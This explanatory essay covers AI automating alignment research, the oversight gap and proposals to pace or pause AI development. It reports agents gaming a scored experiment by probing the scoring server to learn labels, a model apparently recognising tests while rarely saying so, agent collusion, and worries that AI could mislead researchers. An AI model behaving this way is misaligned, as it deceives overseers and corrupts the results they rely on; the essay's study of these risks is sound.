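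The order in which AI gains its abilities could also ruin the plan. Cotra imagines systems that are very good at making their successors learn from less data but bad at everything else, including closely related safety research. AI research could accelerate for six months or a year without developers getting any help with alignment. Then one of those systems might find an algorithm that leads quickly to general superintelligence.

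Some preparations can't wait for AI to do them. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases, which takes a long time and which AI might not be good at soon enough. She recommends that people specialise now in the work that will be hardest for AI later.

### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on the most direct published test of the plan so far, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem meant to resemble people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small language model (the teacher) labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger one (the student) learns from those labels. Researchers want the student to do better than the teacher. A score of 0 means it does no better, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

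The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and chose its own ideas and experiments. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked.

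Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped a lot. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had used quick tests to check whether an idea was any good.

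The comparison with the two researchers isn't entirely fair, because they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and learn from unlimited scores on the test data. But the best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and on coding, where it scored 0.47, double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When the team running the study tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect this was partly because they had tried only a simple way of getting the model's judgements.

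The agents could try so many ideas in five days partly because the models were tiny and each training run took less than two hours. Experiments on near-final systems would be much slower and more expensive. If methods found on small models often fail on large ones, a year of automated research during crunch time would contain far fewer useful attempts than the agents' speed suggests.

The agents also gamed the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, so the teacher was no longer needed. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also found that they could learn the correct label by changing a single prediction and watching whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified the cheating, but they had predicted none of these tricks.

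### Does success on a scored problem carry over?

Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems lack such a clear score. People had already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer, so the experiment didn't test whether AI could tell that a research programme was addressing the wrong problem or that a high score meant nothing.

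How easily a task can be checked may make a very large difference to how well AI does it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares how long the software tasks that AI completes about half the time would take people. That time is about 20 times longer for certain tasks that are easy and cheap to check than for METR's more general set. AI could therefore look like an excellent alignment researcher on scored problems while being much less useful on others.

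Lermen expects this to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A coding test gives a score that is hard to fake, and developers can train on it. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone score. Some alignment questions are conceptual, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to want conflicting things.

Cotra replies that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and that her friends who do it are already getting large speed-ups from AI. Developers could also use AI that is good at AI research to train systems for the missing skills. In "Can we safely automate alignment research?" (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment work, which researchers can judge much as they judge other experiments, from conceptual work, where they often disagree about what a good answer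 looks like. He thinks automating the empirical work first could help with the conceptual work, for instance by producing better ways to train and check AI on questions without clear answers.

Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best model in April 2026. But the researcher had chosen badly in every case, and picking the next step is easier than picking the problem.

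Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks people shouldn't wait for AI to do the alignment work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory, he argues that alignment needs repeated experiments on how to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, rather than one clever idea. He says AI can help but won't be a "magic bullet", and that companies will keep using it for higher-stakes work in the meantime. If he is right, much of the value of a late window depends on experiments people have already done by then.

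### Checking the work and trusting the AI that does it

AI agents could produce far more alignment work than people could check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time reviewers could read only about 100 million words. The gap is roughly ten-thousandfold and grows with computing power. He also expects people to check less carefully after the first few results turn out fine.

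This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because nobody needs to read every failed attempt to judge a finished method. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect that to change if developers reward AI only for results, so they suggest also training it to make its ideas understandable. Other AI systems can read what people can't, and Barak thinks the success of models in monitoring other models may be the most important good news in AI safety so far. But Lermen points out that this requires a trustworthy monitor, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

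Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their book that AI capable of solving alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the task. Yudkowsky has also argued that people can't rely on recognising a good solution, since alignment researchers already disagree about each other's proposals. An AI that wanted to mislead them could give them a persuasive but wrong proposal.

Cotra agrees that misaligned AI would be a huge obstacle, but not only to alignment research. A misaligned system would also have reasons to do bad work on biological defence or on tools that help people reason. She is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early systems without fully trusting them, as long as they are far from superintelligent. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI can be useful while it is still weak enough to supervise.

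Barak was optimistic partly because he had seen little scheming or collusion between models, but he wrote before hundreds of agents colluded in the attack on Hugging Face. Lermen also cites tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, but it mentioned this in only about 1%. This makes a good test result less reassuring, though it doesn't prove deception.

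### Would companies redirect the labour?

Cotra thinks the most likely reason for failure is that companies may not put enough AI to work on safety. A company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 to safety, because its competitors would be using theirs to get ahead. This could still be more safety work than before, but it would be little compared with how fast everything else was moving. Even a public promise of a fifth of a company's computing power may not be enough, as the example of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows.

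Governments could require companies to devote a minimum share of their AI labour to safety research, or companies could agree on one themselves. But regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was really doing, and Cotra doubts they have the technical expertise. She thinks an agreement between companies would probably run into antitrust law. She would like companies to increase the share steadily as AI improves, since a large organisation is unlikely to make a sudden change on that scale in the middle of a race. When she gave the interview, none of their plans specified how much AI labour would go to safety at that point. Anthropic has since reported how it divides its computing power, which makes changes easier to see but doesn't commit the company to making any.

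## How the expectation shapes careers, funding and efforts to buy time

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived soon, through methods already in use, in a world much like today's. He had found it hard to say what anyone should do about a technology that might be decades away.

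His scenario follows an imaginary company called Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems on a wide range of tasks, using people's approval or disapproval of what the systems do. It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one. Magma therefore knows that crunch time has begun and has time to work on alignment.

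Karnofsky thought this case was worth planning for partly because an early arrival would leave the least time to think. He also admitted that people are bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the real world would probably have changed more by then. One assumption already looks generous, since Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

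Magma can try to align its AI by giving more accurate feedback, searching for situations in which it misbehaves, examining its internal workings and using other AI systems to check it. The company then has to decide when to deploy the AI, which may still be misaligned, though a less careful developer may deploy first if Magma waits. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield in which one explosion endangers every runner. He proposes that Magma align its AI, use it to help stop or defend against other developers' dangerous systems, and then deploy it more widely.

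Two forecasters who extended this analysis suggested that companies could agree to deploy whichever system looked safest, no matter who built it. Suppose Magma starts with a 10% chance of having an aligned system and a rival has a 4% chance. If tests lower Magma's estimate for its own system below 4%, it should prefer to let the rival deploy first.

They also estimated what extra effort would achieve. One gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and thought that doubling the effort put into reducing the risk would cut it by about 3%, from 75% to just under 73%. The other gave Magma a 56% chance, and thought that doubling the effort would cut the risk by 0.4%, from 44% to about 43.8%. If every doubling cut the risk by the same proportion, a thousandfold increase in effort, which AI labour might supply, would cut it by about 26% on the first estimate and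 4% on the second.

These are guesses with wide ranges, but they suggest that a lot of extra labour wouldn't make the window safe by itself. The work could still be well worth doing, because even on the second estimate, the thousandfold increase would save an expected 140 million lives if the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone.

### Training for later or working now

Someone who expected transformative AI around 2050 could reasonably spend years on a doctorate, a junior government job or building up the field, much as Ord advised in 2014. 80,000 Hours had long told people to build skills and connections early in their careers. In 2025 it shifted its focus to AGI because its staff thought AGI might well arrive by 2030. In July 2026 its podcast interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez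 and Cox, 2026). Most people who began a doctorate in the autumn of 2026 would still be working on it then.

Whether to train depends on when the window closes. Suppose two years of full-time training would double what a person achieves in each later year, and work in the final year before transformative AI counts five times as much as work in any other year. With a normal year's untrained work set at 1, the totals are:

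| When transformative AI arrives | Work now | Train first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 2 years | 6 | 0 |
| After 3 years | 7 | 10 |
| After 6 years | 10 | 16 |
| Not within a 20-year career | 20 | 36 |

These values are illustrative. If the window closes before training ends, all the value of training is lost. In the other cases training is the better choice, even if no window comes. Expecting a window makes training more attractive, as long as the person finishes in time. Without the fivefold bonus, training would only break even after four years.

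But the table's figures depend on the skill still being scarce in the final year. If AI can do the same work by then, training adds nothing during the window, and the three-year case reverses, with 7 for working now and 5 for training. That possibility favours short training, or jobs that teach useful skills while producing something. Kokotajlo recommends that people who understand hardware build devices for checking what other countries' data centres are doing, and that policy specialists work on chip tracking, whistleblower protection and governments' ability to understand AI. A person who starts on these now will have produced something even if the window comes early.

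Some critics think people who already work at AI companies should quit and tell the public why. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" and argues against it. He would prefer a global pause, but his fallback is for the more careful companies to stay ahead, then stop shortly before superintelligence and use their whole lead to work on alignment. That work would matter most at that point, and resignations now could leave the companies short of good people to do it.

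*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply on the blog of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, compares this fallback with openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race. The tone is different, but both plans are essentially for the good side to build dangerous AI first. The expectation of a crunch time can justify staying at a company almost indefinitely, because the decisive work is always still to come.

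### Paying for AI labour

When 80,000 Hours interviewed Cotra, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries. She thought AI might be better than most of the foundation's human grantees within a few years, in which case most of the money should go on AI labour. Wiblin suggested that the foundation's best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for crunch time and spend them very quickly on computing power. Cotra broadly agreed, but didn't want funders to wait until then to act. If AI became very good at mathematics first, for example, they could move money into mathematical safety research straight away.

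An outside funder might be unable to buy the best AI. A company well ahead of its competitors could keep its strongest models to itself and sell one only slightly better than what they offer. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time began, which would push them to keep selling their best models. But if AI then sped up AI research, a company with a slight lead could widen it.

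Computing power could also become too expensive, because AI companies would want it to build their next models. A foundation could protect itself by holding shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker, or other companies whose value should rise with demand for AI. These shares would be worth most if crunch time came, but they would lose value if AI disappointed, leaving the foundation with less to spend on other things. A foundation could also buy chips, rent them out until crunch time and then use them itself, but it would still need a deal to run the best models on them.

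Slow decisions are another obstacle. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant to a manager, who had to persuade someone more senior, and there could be up to four layers of approval. Nobody would want to approve a billion dollars through that process. Wiblin could imagine the people in charge hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra also worried that AI might be excellent at safety research but still make bad mistakes at grantmaking, so the foundation's staff wouldn't see in their own work how much had changed.

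Funders can move fast in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation's grantees lost money they had been promised. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. But she couldn't look closely at any of them, which would matter much more if each were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For now, she suggested that funders keep testing whether AI can do their grantees' work and track how much of their spending goes to AI. A funder who expects crunch time in six years can then check whether that share is rising fast enough.

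### Work that has to start early

Some funding is more useful now than it would be later, because AI can't speed up every task. Cotra expected political ideas to take years to become familiar. If leaders have never heard of a treaty to slow AI development and use the extra time for safety work, they probably won't ask their AI systems to work out the details. Even if they did, diplomats would still have to meet and agree. Governments also face more obstacles than companies in adopting AI, and Cotra feared that regulators would work much more slowly than the industry as a result.

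MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader version of this argument. They expect AI to produce something like a century of technological progress in a decade once it can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development. People would have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocrats who use AI to hold power, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of these decisions, but others will have to be made before it exists.

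One critic of the paper objected that none of this matters if misaligned AI takes over, which he thought about 90% likely. Moorhouse replied by comparing a person who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If each kind of work is equally easy to make progress on, preventing takeover is worth 60 times as much to the first person as to the second, but the other preparations are still worth about 40% as much. A high estimate of the danger changes how a funder should divide the money, but the other work still has value unless that estimate is close to certainty.

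### Slowing down early or late

A longer window would make all of these plans easier. Cotra hoped that the world would slow down just as an intelligence explosion was starting, and stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. She preferred moving forward very slowly to stopping for ten years and then starting again, because a restart could cause a jump. She also saw a range of options between the default, in which nearly all AI labour might go into improving AI, and a complete stop, in which none would.

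Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists the ability to hold AI development back as one of three things safety depends on, along with safety research and the ability to measure risk. If there is a distinct crunch time, a month of delay during it should be worth more than a month of delay before it. This was part of the case against pausing AI development in 2023. The GPT-4-era essay *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a pause would have restricted alignment researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

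A pause could even shorten crunch time, as one reader of the essay pointed out. If chips and research ideas keep accumulating during the pause, progress may partly catch up once it ends, so powerful AI would arrive later but after a shorter crunch time. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the opposite approach of bringing the intelligence explosion forward, so that fewer easy improvements are left when it happens and its fastest period is less extreme. But nobody knows where the explosion starts, so trying to spread it out could set it off.

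Waiting for the ideal moment is dangerous for the same reason. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares halting only when a model looks dangerous to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* suggests that people mostly don't have to choose between slowing AI now and slowing it during crunch time. A law that slows AI now probably makes similar laws easier to pass later. The main exception is a company's lead over its competitors, which can't be used during crunch time if the company has already used it up. A temporary ban on very large training runs would let smaller developers catch up, while more expensive computing power would slow everyone by roughly the same amount. Stein-Perlman therefore recommends early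 measures that preserve the leaders' advantage.

### What a deal between countries could add

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would add about a decade. The United States and China would agree not to allow an intelligence explosion and would check each other's compliance. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when developers would pause at systems that outperform the best human experts. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040. Developers would publish their research, and other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up.

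The plan also addresses the risk of a shorter window after a pause. If the agreement collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it, so that a new race would start with about as much computing power as the old one. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and that the first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

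Kokotajlo thinks a few months wouldn't be enough, because a capable misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some of their training with a different design. He isn't sure that ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough if a billion aligned AIs did the research, thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

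The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%, so funders and campaigners can't assume they will get those ten years. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

### How much time one company can buy

Without a deal, a careful company can slow down only for about as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic warned in June that a company slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. CA23 expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead of its competitors when it would want to use that lead to work on alignment (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

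Anthropic has nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. One reader on LessWrong wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

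The AI Futures Project modelled the effect on dangerous capabilities as a median delay of only 2–3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the model can still gain much of the missed progress later. The figure measures lost progress, not what the safety teams might achieve in that time.

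Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60–90 days before companies can use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

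| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
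| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods lengthen the window as well as delaying it. A 60–90-day wait delays the automation of AI research by about two months and that of most office work by up to five. This adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months to the period between the two, when AI labour should be most useful for safety. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so the gain is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

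### Amodei's case against a full pause, and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks companies can build it safely. He also thinks a leading company can improve its competitors. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

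The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to reach a deal with China. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China.

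A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, so they would learn less if those models were weaker, and they would have fewer advances to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks critics of unilateral pauses have attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, on terms that suit its own teams. The company would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if other companies didn't follow.

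Being able to resume makes a large difference to whether a company should pause. One commenter on the Anthropic delay imagined an 80% chance of a good outcome if a careful company leads and 60% if another does. Suppose the chance rises to 90% if everyone slows down. If a company stops for good and is certain to lose its lead unless the others follow, stopping improves the odds only when the chance that they follow is above two-thirds. If a short pause carries only a 10% risk of losing the lead, a chance of about one in six is enough.

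Irving also doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do too. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors were doing, which companies rarely do. His own plan has a similar weakness. The company that paused would have to judge whether the others were really following or only saying so, and it would lose some of its lead each week it spent deciding.
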